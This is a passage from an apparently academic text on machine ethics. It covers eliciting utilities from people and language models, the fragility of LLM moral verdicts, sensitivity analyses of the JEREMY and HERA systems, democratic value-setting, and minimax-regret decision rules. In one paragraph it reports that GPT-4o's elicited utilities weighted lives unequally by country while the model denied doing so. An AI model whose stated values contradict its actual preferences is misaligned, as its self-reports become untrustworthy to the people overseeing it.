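Johnston and colleagues asked about whole policies for hospital beds because some values concern the overall pattern of decisions. Flanigan and Si show that comparisons between single outcomes can miss these values completely.

Here is a small case adapted from theirs. A charity has one box of food to give away on Monday and another on Tuesday, and each can go to the Kellys or the Moores. Eva and Frank are both related to the Kellys. Eva cares only about how much her family gets. Frank cares a little about this, with a weight of 0.1, but mostly wants both households to get something, with a weight of 0.9. They rate the four possible rules as follows:

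| Monday's box | Tuesday's box | Family score | Equality score | Eva's utility | Frank's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kellys | Kellys | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Kellys | Moores | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Moores | Kellys | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Moores | Moores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher asks who should get Monday's box. Eva says the Kellys. Frank's answer depends on who will get Tuesday's box. If the Moores will, equality favours giving Monday's to the Kellys. If the Kellys will, equality favours the Moores just as strongly. The researcher does not say which will happen, so if Frank treats the two possibilities alike, the equality considerations cancel out. That leaves only his slight preference for his family, so he also says the Kellys. The same happens when the researcher asks about Tuesday's box.

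Eva and Frank gave identical answers, so a program that learns from either of them will send both boxes to the Kellys. Eva gets her favourite rule, but Frank gets one worth 0.10 to him when he could have had one worth 0.95.

Asking Eva and Frank the same questions many times would not distinguish them either, because under a Bradley-Terry model we can't tell a weak preference from inconsistent answering. Frank's preference for the Kellys in each question is a tenth as strong as Eva's (0.05 against 0.5), so his answers would vary more if both were equally sensitive to differences in utility. But if Frank is ten times as sensitive, both may choose the Kellys 62 per cent of the time. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority's implications balance out exactly like this, no number of single comparisons can reveal how much weight a person gives it.

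Elicited answers can be misleading when the implications of each option nearly balance. Suppose Grace wants the Kellys to get 55 per cent of the food and the Moores 45 per cent. There are two boxes, so the closest split is one each. She is asked who should get each box without knowing where the other will go. Choosing the Kellys ensures that they get some food, and choosing the Moores ensures that the Moores do. Grace thinks it would be slightly worse for the Kellys to get nothing, so she answers "the Kellys" both times, and a program that takes her answers at face value gives them both boxes.

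These results depend on how people handle what a question leaves out. Frank might assume that the charity will alternate between the families, or he might remember that he gave Monday's box to the Kellys and give Tuesday's to the Moores. A standard model would probably treat his switch as noise, although alternating is what he cares about.

Designers can also include more of the decision rule in each question. Participants in the Pittsburgh food project could see how many weeks had passed since each organisation's last donation, so each comparison included some information about earlier decisions. The hospital-bed study included even more of the rule by using comparisons of entire policies.

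### What forced answers hide

Flanigan and Si also consider people who, unlike Frank, have no decisive answer because their priorities conflict, such as someone who must choose between saving her mother and saving 1,000 strangers. This conflict differs from indifference, which she might feel about whether a trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag. But if she has to pick one option, her choice is recorded as an ordinary preference in both cases.

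This kind of conflict seems to be common. Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying that a choice was difficult, and found at least one sign in 18 of them. One participant picked a patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

To estimate the damage from indecision, Flanigan and Si simulated people with known weights on five features. When undecided, a simulated person tossed a coin, followed its most important relevant feature, or picked the candidate most like itself. The program that learned from the answers treated them as following a standard Bradley-Terry model, although they did not.

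| How the simulated person settles a hard choice | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important feature | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like itself | 2.6% | 39% |

The losses are shares of the utility at stake. The learned weights were off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error, yet the average decision was nearly as good as with the true weights. Forced answers may therefore do little harm if a program makes many routine choices. They are more worrying if someone takes the weights to show what people value, or if a single bad decision could do great harm. How often real people settle hard choices in these ways is unknown.

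### Language models as a source of utilities

Since surveys are slow and people change their minds, a designer might instead take utilities from a language model, which can answer thousands of comparisons in an afternoon. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that large models' answers are coherent enough to derive utilities from. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, requiring them to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, combined the answers and fitted a random-utility model.

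The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one with patients X, Y and Z. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

The elicited utilities were coherent but unattractive. Mazeika and colleagues compared different numbers of lives in different countries and calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. When asked directly, the same model may answer that it does not value people differently by country.

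A utilitarian has another reason to be wary of these numbers. The researchers fitted a curve in which utility grows with the logarithm of the number of lives, so going from 1 life to 10 adds as much utility as going from 10 to 100. If every life counted equally, the second increase would be ten times as large as the first.

Later models give similarly orderly answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports tests on seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, using outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. Fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices that had not been used to fit them. But the paper's full title includes the phrase "utility-behavior gap", so a good fit to a model's stated choices should not be taken as a guide to what it does.

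Such tests keep the form of the question fixed, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) varied it in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They took 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had a separate model rewrite them without changing the central conflict. Four models then made 129,156 judgments about who was at fault in the rewritten versions.

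Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5 per cent of the models' verdicts. This is about what chance would produce, since verdicts also changed in 4 to 13 per cent of cases when the text stayed the same. Retelling the story from a different point of view, such as the third person, changed 24.3 per cent.

Some of these changes may be reasonable, because a person telling her own story may leave out what makes her look bad, and a careful judge might treat it differently from a neutral account. That reason does not apply to changes in the instructions. In a further test, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict, or moved the instructions to another part of the prompt. Verdicts under different structured formats matched only 67.6 per cent of the time.

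The four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were no longer recent in 2026. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 16 models, including newer ones from the GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 series. It presented each of 14 dilemmas in two versions, one proposing that someone should do something, such as override a patient's refusal of treatment, and the other that they should not. The study counted a model as endorsing the action if it agreed with the first version or disagreed with the second.

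Four small models endorsed the action 24 per cent of the time with the positive wording and 77 per cent with the negative, because they disagreed with about three quarters of the statements with either wording. The commercial models were mostly more consistent, but agreement among all the models fell from 73 per cent with the positive wording to 59 per cent with the negative.

The scoring exaggerates the problem somewhat, because someone can reject a ban on an action without endorsing the action. People who read a sample of the responses found that the agree-or-disagree format had overcounted endorsements by 38 per cent, but they also confirmed that the instability was real. Elkins and Chun found no improvement when they made the models' output deterministic, so random sampling was not the cause. Reasoning before answering helped more, as a version of Grok 4.1 that reasoned first was 57 per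 cent less sensitive to framing than the version that did not.

A model can have orderly utilities and still give unstable verdicts, because it may rank outcomes consistently under one form of question and differently under another. The students in Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments similarly ranked bets differently when pricing them than when choosing between them. Combining answers across wordings may produce a smoother ranking, but it can also hide the problem. If a model always picks whichever outcome is labeled A, asking in both orders gives each outcome half the votes, and the fitted utilities come out equal, as if the model were indifferent.

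## When is a utility value arbitrary, and does it matter?

Even steady and complete answers would not show that a machine ought to act on them. Mr. Smith's daughter might ask why the robot's designers gave her father's false belief a utility of −1. They could reply that they had to enter some number, but that would not explain why they chose −1 rather than a number that would make the robot tell him the truth. If there is no reason to prefer −1 to such a number, the value is arbitrary.

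An inexact value need not be arbitrary in this sense. Nobody could defend −1 against −1.1, but the robot lies either way, so the difference needs no defence. An objection to arbitrary values therefore has to concern a particular decision. It runs as follows:

1. The verdict depends on the utilities, because other utilities would reverse it.
2. Some of the utilities that would reverse it are as well supported as the ones in the machine.
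3. A verdict that rests on an unsupported choice is itself unsupported.

If all three claims are true, the machine's verdict is unsupported.

### How far the values can move

A sensitivity analysis varies the inputs until the recommended option changes. This shows how much the recommendation depends on each value, and which other values a critic would have to defend to change it. The calculations below start from the values in JEREMY and HERA, but neither system's designers did these calculations. The JEREMY calculations use the care home's choice between a concert for one resident (1.6) and a film for three (1.5).

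| Verdict | Value varied | When the verdict reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the concert | "Very pleasurable", coded 2 | Below 1.875 |
| Hold the concert | "Somewhat pleasurable", coded 1 | Above 1.067 |
| Hold the concert | "Very likely", coded 0.8 | Below 0.75 |
| Hold the concert | "Somewhat likely", coded 0.5 | Above 0.533 |
| Lie to Mr. Smith | False belief, −1 | Below −10 |
| Lie to Mr. Smith | False belief, if being unhealthy counts 0 instead of −5 | Below −5 |
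| Throw the switch | Values of the deaths and survivals | Only if one death is worse than five |

Changing any one of JEREMY's codes by less than 7 per cent is enough to give the residents a film. Smaller changes are enough in combination. With "very pleasurable" at 1.94 and "somewhat likely" at 0.52, the film scores higher, by 1.56 to 1.552, although neither change alone would reverse the result.

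The lie survives much larger changes. If the false belief has a utility of *f*, lying scores *f* + 5 and honesty scores −5, so HERA permits lying until *f* falls below −10. Counting illness as 0 halves the difference that health makes, which moves the threshold to −5. A less obvious change has the same effect. If the designers had scored the false belief symmetrically, as they did deaths and survivals, honesty would earn credit for avoiding it, and the threshold would again be −5. With both changes, it would be −2.5. (Adding the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 to the original values also gives −5 when only Mr. Smith counts, which is why −8 was enough to make the robot honest in that version.)

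The trolley verdict hardly depends on the utility values. HERA permits throwing the switch whether each death counts as −1 or −1,000, and even if the one person counts for nearly five times as much as each of the others. People who think it is wrong to throw the switch usually reject the utilitarian rule itself, and changing the values cannot settle that dispute.

### Are the other values as well supported?

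Anderson and colleagues state JEREMY's codes without giving reasons. Someone could check the likelihood codes by recording how often outcomes that users call "very likely" happen. If they happened 72 per cent of the time, 0.8 would be wrong and correcting it would favour the film. The pleasure codes cannot be checked this way, because "very pleasurable" means only more than "somewhat pleasurable", and 1.8 fits that description as well as 2 does. So in the concert case, the critic is right that an equally good value reverses the verdict.

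The critic has a harder task with the lie. Lindner and colleagues mention that some consequentialists think lying is wrong because false beliefs are bad. This is a reason to assign a negative utility but not one of any particular size. It does not follow that all negative values are equally well supported. The verdict in the original model would reverse only if Mr. Smith's belief in a tall story about a junkyard were worse than the whole difference between health and illness, and few people would accept that. A better criticism is that the model leaves out the chance that Mr. Smith discovers the lie and stops trusting anyone who looks after him.

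There is also a general argument that no set of weights can be better supported than its rivals. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) applies this to machines, arguing that such values have no correct weights, so more information could never reveal them. One of his examples is a content moderation system that has to balance free expression, users' safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. He argues that adding up weighted scores for these suppresses a conflict that no weighting can resolve.

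However, weights can be wrong even if no single set is right. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) agrees that moral philosophy often cannot single out one set of precise weights, but he draws on a model in which several weightings of the objectives are permissible and others are not. A choice is hard exactly when permissible weightings lead to different options. So even if Berlin was right, a critic of a particular verdict still has to show that some permissible weighting reverses it. That is easy for the concert and at least debatable for the lie. In the trolley case, it would require a permissible weighting on which one death is worse than five.

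### When an arbitrary choice does no harm

A care home can reasonably hold a concert without proving that a film would have been worse. Wang gives the similar example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. If neither is better, picking one arbitrarily seems appropriate. He contrasts this with a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home to care for his mother. Tossing a coin seems inappropriate there, and the student is under pressure to think further.

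So a decision that rests on an unsupported value may still be acceptable, provided every option it might have led to is acceptable too. But the claim that the concert is *better* is unsupported. JEREMY displays only the action with the highest total, so its user would not learn that the film's total was within 0.1 of the concert's.

An arbitrary value matters more when it is used repeatedly. If the care home tossed a coin every week, film lovers would get their way about half the time. A machine with "very pleasurable" fixed at 2 will decide against them every time the same choice comes up. Wang describes a similar problem in self-driving cars, where engineers set the weights on safety, comfort and progress by trying them out in test scenarios. He says nobody claims that the results are a defensible ethical judgement about how to distribute risk. One slightly arbitrary change of course may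 not matter, but the same weights applied over millions of journeys could leave cyclists facing more of the risk than passengers.

Designers cannot claim that any value would do when one of the options may seriously wrong somebody. If deceiving Mr. Smith is wrong unless his health matters enough to outweigh the deception, the value they choose determines whether the robot wrongs him, so they cannot defend the lie by saying that they had to enter some value.

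### What elicitation adds

Suppose researchers ask 500 people to weigh a false belief like Mr. Smith's against his health, and their answers imply a utility of −1. The survey supports −1 over −11 as a record of what these people think, but it does not settle whether −1 is also a better guide to what the robot should do.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker trace the confusion to two meanings of "values". The word can mean what people see as desirable, which researchers can observe, or ethical principles, which they cannot derive from observation alone. Someone who argues that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest commits the naturalistic fallacy of inferring what ought to be done from what is the case. Adding the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human values would make such inferences valid. But Kim and colleagues find that premise plainly unacceptable, since most people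 cheat a little and whole societies have condoned slavery.

One of their examples is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. It behaved well because the pedestrians did, and it might have learned to jostle if it had been trained on a crowded New York street. Its designers could prevent this by choosing better pedestrians to learn from, but then the designers' judgement about which pedestrians are better, rather than the observations, would justify the wheelchair's behaviour.

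This objection is stronger against some elicited utilities than others. If Mr. Smith would give up three of his next ten years to be healthy, his answer is evidence of how good his present life is for him. Using it this way doesn't infer an "ought" from an "is", because the claim that his good ought to count comes from the utilitarian principle, not from the survey. Kim and colleagues allow that people's preferences may at best be rough indicators of utility in this sense. But when a survey asks who should get a kidney, a respondent may turn down the heavy drinker because she thinks he deserves less, not because he would benefit less. Using her answer as a weight assumes that her moral judgement is right, or that the machine should follow it anyway.

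According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), developers of language models still substitute preferences for values, a practice that assumes, among other things, that preferences represent human values adequately. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that people form preferences from reasons and from concepts such as honesty or health, while a utility function records only the resulting trade-off. Half of the 500 respondents might accept the lie because it is small, and the other half because Mr. Smith is in danger. Both groups' answers could yield a utility of −1, but the groups would disagree about a bigger lie to a man in no danger, and the robot could not infer that disagreement from the number.

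Elicitation also requires moral choices. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that asking the public "relocates" the moral question, because somebody still has to decide whose answers count, how to obtain and measure them, and how to combine them. They observe that setting the picture filter on a person's own phone by averaging everyone's views on nudity would violate her autonomy. Mr. Smith could similarly object that 500 strangers should not decide how much being deceived matters to him.

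In their main example, the outcome depends on how the same pluses and minuses are combined. A moderation system has to decide whether to remove the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Removing it scores a plus for protecting children and a minus for suppressing history. Leaving it up scores a minus for failing to protect children, a plus for preserving history, and another plus because the photograph is in the public domain. Counting the pluses favours leaving it up, by two to one. If one decisive consideration settles each option's score, the two can tie. If any minus rules an option out, neither is permissible. The earlier choices between a standard gamble and a time trade-off, and between two ways of normalising utilities, affected the outcome in a similar way. So even when elicitation replaces an arbitrary number with a measured one, the choice of method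 can still be arbitrary.

### Letting the people affected decide

Supporters of democratic methods can accept nearly all of this. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) holds that the central task is to find fair principles for AI that people with widely different moral beliefs endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral principles.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, set out how a democratic approach might justify a machine's values. Reasonable people disagree about how much different considerations matter, and about whether there is a correct answer at all, so nobody can justify the values by proving them correct. Yet the values may restrict what people can do, as when a car won't go above a certain speed or a shopping assistant won't buy meat. The people who chose the values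 are then coercing others through the machine, and coercion needs a justification. Giving everyone affected a say could provide a political justification in place of proof.

Speed limits show the appeal of this idea. No argument proves that a limit should be 30 miles per hour rather than 31, but that does not excuse a driver caught at 40. There had to be some limit, a legitimate authority chose this one, and drivers can campaign to change it. If the residents of a care home and their families had agreed on −1 for a false belief, the home could defend the figure in the same way. According to this reply, the way people chose the values behind a verdict can support it even if no theory favours those values.

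A large group may also be more likely to find the right answer, if there is one. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people vote independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the majority is wrong just as often. Steingrüber and Baum add that the theorem could also apply to a panel of experts. The theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists, which is hard to reconcile with the uncertainty that motivated the democratic approach.

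They raise further difficulties for the political justification. A fair vote assumes that people should have an equal say, and someone could reasonably reject that assumption or the voting rule. The values everyone can agree on may give a machine too little guidance, and adding others brings back the risk of imposing values on people. Whether a machine coerces anyone also depends on what alternatives people have. A customer whose shopping assistant refuses to buy meat can use another assistant, just as she can leave a vegan supermarket for an ordinary one. Mr. Smith probably has only the robot that his carers gave him, so the case for giving him a say is much stronger.

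Fair procedures can also have bad results. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) distinguishes the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces, and notes that majorities have endorsed discrimination. Kazeev and Phan want AI systems to treat honesty as a limit on how they pursue good outcomes, so that no benefit can justify a deception. On this view, the robot should not lie even if the care home's residents voted unanimously for −1.

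Most existing projects would not provide a democratic justification anyway. Steingrüber and Baum point out that crowdsourced judgements and reward models are techniques for putting values into a machine, and that either could use answers from experts or the public. Visitors to the Moral Machine judged accident scenarios but did not vote on a law for cars. The Pittsburgh food project came closer, but it left out the people who eat the food.

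### The house that would not evacuate

People can also approve values without knowing what a machine will do with them. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a case from their work on Juno, a reimplementation of HERA. There is a fire in a smart home, and it is dark. The home can switch on the lights and tell the occupants to evacuate, but they can't see to leave unless the lights are on. The designers gave the lights a utility of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a utility of 10.

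Both numbers look reasonable. A plain utilitarian sum gives 9 for switching on the lights and evacuating, −1 for switching on the lights alone, and 0 for doing nothing or for attempting an evacuation in the dark. A utilitarian house would therefore switch on the lights and evacuate everyone, and it would do the same for any utility of the lights above −10.

Juno was applying the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one. The lights had a negative utility and were a means of escape, so the system ruled out the evacuation. The size of the numbers made no difference. The system would still have ruled it out if the lights had a utility of −0.001 or safety had a utility of a million. The designers had not fully grasped this condition when they wrote the model. Dennis and Fisher report that the creators of Juno could not agree on a satisfactory solution.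 They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further effect of the lights, so that the bad consequence is no longer a means of escape.

The fault therefore lay in how the double-effect rule used the −1. The case counts against relying on approval of the inputs, but not against adding utilities. Some researchers suggest that stakeholders can "sign off" a system whose values are explicit, but residents who saw only "lights −1, safety 10" would probably have signed off this one. Dennis and Fisher recommend also checking particular scenarios. For the smart home, they tried to verify that it always chose to evacuate during a fire, by day or by night. A democratic procedure would need similar checks, because voting for a number does little to justify decisions the voters did not foresee.

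### Trade-offs that nobody can avoid

A defender of utilities may answer that trade-offs remain even when a robot doesn't use numbers. A robot that never lies to Mr. Smith gives up his health to avoid deceiving him, so it acts as if the false belief had a utility below −10. Hibbard (2015) argues in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that utility functions can express any complete and transitive preferences among outcomes, and that preferences without these properties do not support choosing a most preferred outcome. He adds that ethical rules can conflict, and that a utility function provides a way to resolve such conflicts.

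Even Spizzirri accepts part of this. A system can keep several objectives separate and list the options that are not worse on every count. But to act, it needs an implicit weighting, an arbitrary way to break ties, or a human to decide.

This reply answers a critic who thinks a machine without numbers would be free of arbitrary choices, but it does not help show that −1 is right. It also overstates what a choice commits someone to. A care home that forbids its robot to tell this lie need only accept that the false belief is worse than −10, a much weaker claim than assigning it an exact value. If the home forbids lying because residents have a right to the truth, it need not have a view on how bad a false belief is.

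Another defence is that critics can challenge an explicit number, whereas they might never notice a carer's habit of telling white lies. Baum and Slavkovik similarly conclude that, without a consensus on moral principles, the best a decision process can do is make its assumptions explicit, allow scrutiny and stay open to revision. This defence supports publishing the values and changing them when criticism succeeds. It does little to justify a value that only the engineers see, or one that nobody can alter once the robot is in use. Spizzirri considers the inability to alter a value the decisive fault. He objects to closing a specification so that experience can no longer correct it, not to specifying values as such.

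### Revising values against judgements about cases

Criticising values requires a standard for telling better ones from worse. Anderson and colleagues took theirs from the philosopher John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which repeatedly adjusts principles and judgements about particular cases in light of each other. As part of their method for MedEthEx, they test the principle the system has learned on further cases and refine it to fit ethicists' judgements.

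The same method could constrain the value of Mr. Smith's false belief. Suppose his carers have settled how much various improvements in his health are worth, on the scale where health is 10 better than illness. They all agree on three cases:

- The robot should not deceive him to get him to take a slightly longer walk, which is worth 2.
- It should deceive him if he refuses to leave a burning kitchen and nothing else will move him, which is worth 50.
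- It should deceive him to prevent a fall that would put him in hospital, which is worth 15.

If the false belief is equally bad in all three cases, its utility must be between −15 and −2. The designers' −1, already unsupported, then also conflicts with a judgement that everybody shares, because it would make the robot lie to him for the sake of the longer walk. However, the range includes values on both sides of −10, so these judgements do not settle whether the robot should tell the story about the junkyard.

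A designer can also misuse the method by first deciding that the robot should lie and then choosing a value that produces this verdict. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) points out that adjusting utilities can support or even enforce specific decisions. A value chosen this way records the designer's opinion of the case, so it cannot also be evidence for that opinion. The carers' range is better evidence because it comes from other cases and could have led to the opposite verdict.

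Sometimes the designer should revise more than the utility values. Baum and colleagues imagine a hospital robot with enough power to resuscitate the patient in front of it, but not to return to its charger afterwards. Other patients will probably need resuscitation later. If each life is worth 100 and recharging gives the robot an 80 per cent chance of saving each of two later patients, leaving has an expected utility of 160 and staying has 100. At least some ethicists would say that the robot should stay. The designer could make it stay by valuing the present patient's life at more than 160, but it is hard to see why that life should be worth so much more than the next one. Baum and colleagues conclude that the robot needs explicit moral constraints in addition to utilities. A utilitarian might instead revise the judgement about the case, or argue that the calculation should include patients'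 trust in robots.

Judgements about cases are fallible too. Kim and colleagues cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details changed people's intuitions, and others in which professional ethicists' intuitions differed little from everyone else's. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their system can learn a principle only to the extent that ethicists agree. Another care home, with stricter views on honesty, might start from different cases and get a range entirely below −10. Its robot would then tell Mr. Smith the truth, and neither home could show that the other was mistaken just by citing its own judgements.

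## Can a machine decide without exact utilities?

The first care home's judgements put the utility of Mr. Smith's false belief between −15 and −2, and its robot still has to decide whether to lie. The designers could pick a number from that range, but their choice would be arbitrary if an equally good number reversed the decision. Or they could build a robot that doesn't need an exact utility for every outcome. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, but each requires the designer to settle something else instead.

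### Good and bad without amounts

HERA includes a Pareto principle, which uses only the sign of each consequence's utility. Lindner and colleagues define it in terms of dominance. One option dominates another if it meets three conditions:

- It has every good consequence that the other option has.
- It has no bad consequence that the other option lacks.
- It has a good consequence that the other lacks, or avoids a bad one that the other has.

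The principle permits every option that no alternative dominates. A designer only has to decide whether a false belief is good or bad, so utilities of −1 and −11 have the same effect.

In the boat dilemma, the biggest person dies whatever the crew does, and throwing that person overboard saves the other three. Throwing therefore dominates refraining, so the principle forbids refraining, however much each life is worth. In the trolley dilemma, throwing the switch kills someone who would otherwise live, and refraining kills five others. Neither option dominates, so the principle permits both. It would still permit both if five million people were on the main track. It also permits the robot either to lie to Mr. Smith or be honest with him.

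An option does not dominate another if it is worse in even one trivial respect. In the example of the smart home that would not evacuate its occupants, the designers gave a small negative utility to turning on the lights, because this uses electricity. Doing nothing keeps the lights off, so evacuating does not dominate it, and a house that followed the Pareto principle could leave its occupants in the fire.

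The principle may still be useful for recognising hard cases. Lindner and colleagues cite a psychological study in which this principle and the utilitarian principle gave different results in exactly the cases that people rated morally difficult.

### Uncertainty about what is good

A robot may not even know whether an outcome's utility is positive or negative. In that case, HERA can hold several models of the same situation, each with its own utilities and probability. Lindner and colleagues illustrate this with Cake or Death, in which a robot can either bake a cake or kill three people and doesn't know which is good. A cake is worth 1 or −1, and the three deaths are worth 3 or −3.

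The robot learns by watching people. It assumes that they praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and a bad thing with probability 0.2, and that they condemn things with the reverse probabilities. It first sees someone praise a cake, then sees someone condemn a death:

| Cakes | Deaths | Initial probability | After the praise | After the condemnation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
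| Good | Bad | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Bad | Good | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Good | Good | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The robot judges an action by adding up the probabilities of the models in which a given principle permits it. Under the utilitarian principle, baking starts with a 0.5 probability of being permitted. The praise doesn't change this, because if deaths were good, three deaths would still be worth more than a cake. The condemnation raises it to 0.8. Under the Pareto principle, killing still has a 0.36 probability of being permitted at the end, partly because it doesn't produce a cake, which is an advantage if cakes are bad.

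With this method, the designer doesn't have to commit to one set of utilities, but each model still contains exact utilities. The designer also supplies the list of models and the figures of 0.8 and 0.2. The robot treats praise as evidence of goodness, so it would learn to be cruel if the people around it praised cruelty.

The probability that an action is permissible also leaves out how bad a mistake would be. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to a model in which Mr. Smith's false belief has a utility of −9, and 0.4 to one in which it has a utility of −100. HERA permits the lie if that utility is above −10, so lying is permissible with probability 0.6. A robot that chose the action most likely to be permissible would lie, although the expected utility of the false belief is −45.4. Expected utility would account for the stakes, but the designer would then have to justify the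 −100.

### Ranges of values

Suppose the robot can get Mr. Smith to follow a full exercise programme, which improves his health by 10 but takes three lies, or to go for short walks, which improves it by 4 and takes one lie. His carers agree that each lie costs *w*, and that *w* is between 1 and 4, but no more than that. The programme is then worth 10 − 3*w* and the walks are worth 4 − *w*:

| | *w* = 1 | *w* = 3 | *w* = 4 | Worst value | Largest regret |
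|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full programme | 7 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Short walks | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The options tie at *w* = 3. If the carers could agree that *w*, the disutility of a lie, is below 3, the robot should choose the programme, and nobody would need a more exact value. Their range includes values above and below 3, so the robot needs another rule.

A machine without exact utilities could choose the option whose worst possible value is highest. The programme's worst value is −2 and the walks' is 0, so the robot would choose the walks.

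Or it could minimise the largest possible regret. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) defines the regret of a decision *d*, if *u* is the true utility function, as

R(d, u) = max u(d′) − u(d)

where the maximum runs over all available decisions *d′*. Regret is therefore the utility lost by not making the best decision. If *w* is 4, the programme is 2 worse than the walks. If *w* is 1, the walks are 4 worse than the programme. The robot would choose the programme, since its largest regret is smaller.

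Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, favour minimax regret. They consider the worst-case rule too conservative, because it can reject an option over one bad possibility, regardless of whether any alternative would do much better elsewhere in the range. Minimax regret also guarantees that the walks can't beat the programme by more than 2, whatever the value of *w*.

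A carer who thinks it is worse to wrong Mr. Smith than to miss an improvement in his health could reasonably prefer the worst-case rule, because it ensures that the robot never does more harm than good. So choosing between the two rules is a further value judgement. Treating every value of *w* as equally probable would favour the programme by 2.5 to 1.5, but it would not avoid that judgement, because it adds an assumption that the carers never made.

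The choice also depends on the ends of the range. If *w* could be as high as 6, the programme's largest regret would be 6, and minimising the largest regret would mean choosing the walks. The two options' largest regrets are equal when the top of the range is 5, so the carers have to justify a top of 4 rather than one above 5.

An option that the robot would never choose can also reverse its decision, as it could when we normalised Ann's and Ben's utilities. Suppose a third option would lower Mr. Smith's health by 5 but stop someone else from telling him two lies. It is worth 2*w* − 5, which is −3 when *w* is 1 and 3 when *w* is 4. Adding this option raises the programme's largest regret from 2 to 5. The walks' largest regret stays at 4 and the new option's is 10, so the robot now chooses the walks.

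### Asking only what matters

Another response to a wide range is to ask more questions. Regan and Boutilier's program uses yes-or-no questions about whether a value is at least as high as some bound. These are easier to answer than a question about the exact number, and the program can turn them into standard gambles. If the carers answer a question about whether a lie lowers utility by at least 3, either answer settles the choice between the programme and the walks. With a bound of 2, only a "no" would settle it.

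The program looks for questions that would reduce the largest regret, and ignores values that cannot affect the decision. *RIGA* (2023) describes a general form of this approach, in which the program keeps asking until the minimax regret falls below a tolerance chosen in advance. If the tolerance is 0, the recommended option is certain to be the best. A higher tolerance requires fewer questions, but somebody has to decide how much loss is acceptable.

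The guarantee also depends on correct answers. According to *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015), methods based on minimax regret assume perfect feedback and cannot handle contradictory answers. If a tired carer wrongly answers that the penalty for a lie is less than 3, the program discards the true value and reports a regret of 0. The hospital-bed study allowed for some mistakes, which leaves a wider range of possible values after each answer.

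Deciding without exact utilities can also take a lot of computation. Regan and Boutilier's exact method for planning a sequence of actions involves solving an optimisation problem with a separate yes-or-no variable for every combination of situation and action. They also offer a faster approximation, but it may underestimate the regret.

Ranges can also help with comparisons between people. Before any normalisation, plan X beat plan W for Ann and Ben as long as one unit of Ann's utility was worth less than 1.11 units of Ben's. A scheduler who was confident only that the figure was between 0.5 and 1 could still choose X.

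### Utility classes

Some people object to any trade-off between certain outcomes, even an inexact one. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) note that if an injury is worth −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which they say does not match intuition. The 2023 program by Kolker and colleagues lets a designer avoid such trade-offs by sorting utilities into ranked classes. Any utility in a higher class outweighs every utility of the same sign in a lower class. A designer who puts deaths in a higher class than injuries doesn't have to say how many injuries equal a death.

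The program chooses between actions by a procedure called hypothetical retrospection, which Hansson developed for ethical decisions under uncertainty. It imagines looking back on a decision from the end of each way that things might turn out. From each of these endpoints, it starts with an argument that the decision was acceptable, then asks two questions about every possible outcome of the alternatives:

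1. Would that outcome have been better than this one?
2. Did the alternative also have better prospects when the decision was made?

If both answers are yes, the argument fails. Suppose someone can either take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If they toss and lose, they can admit that the apple would have been better than nothing, but reply that the toss had better prospects. They can't give that reply if they took the apple. The program chooses an action whose arguments all succeed. If there isn't one, it chooses the action most likely to lead to an outcome from which its argument succeeds.

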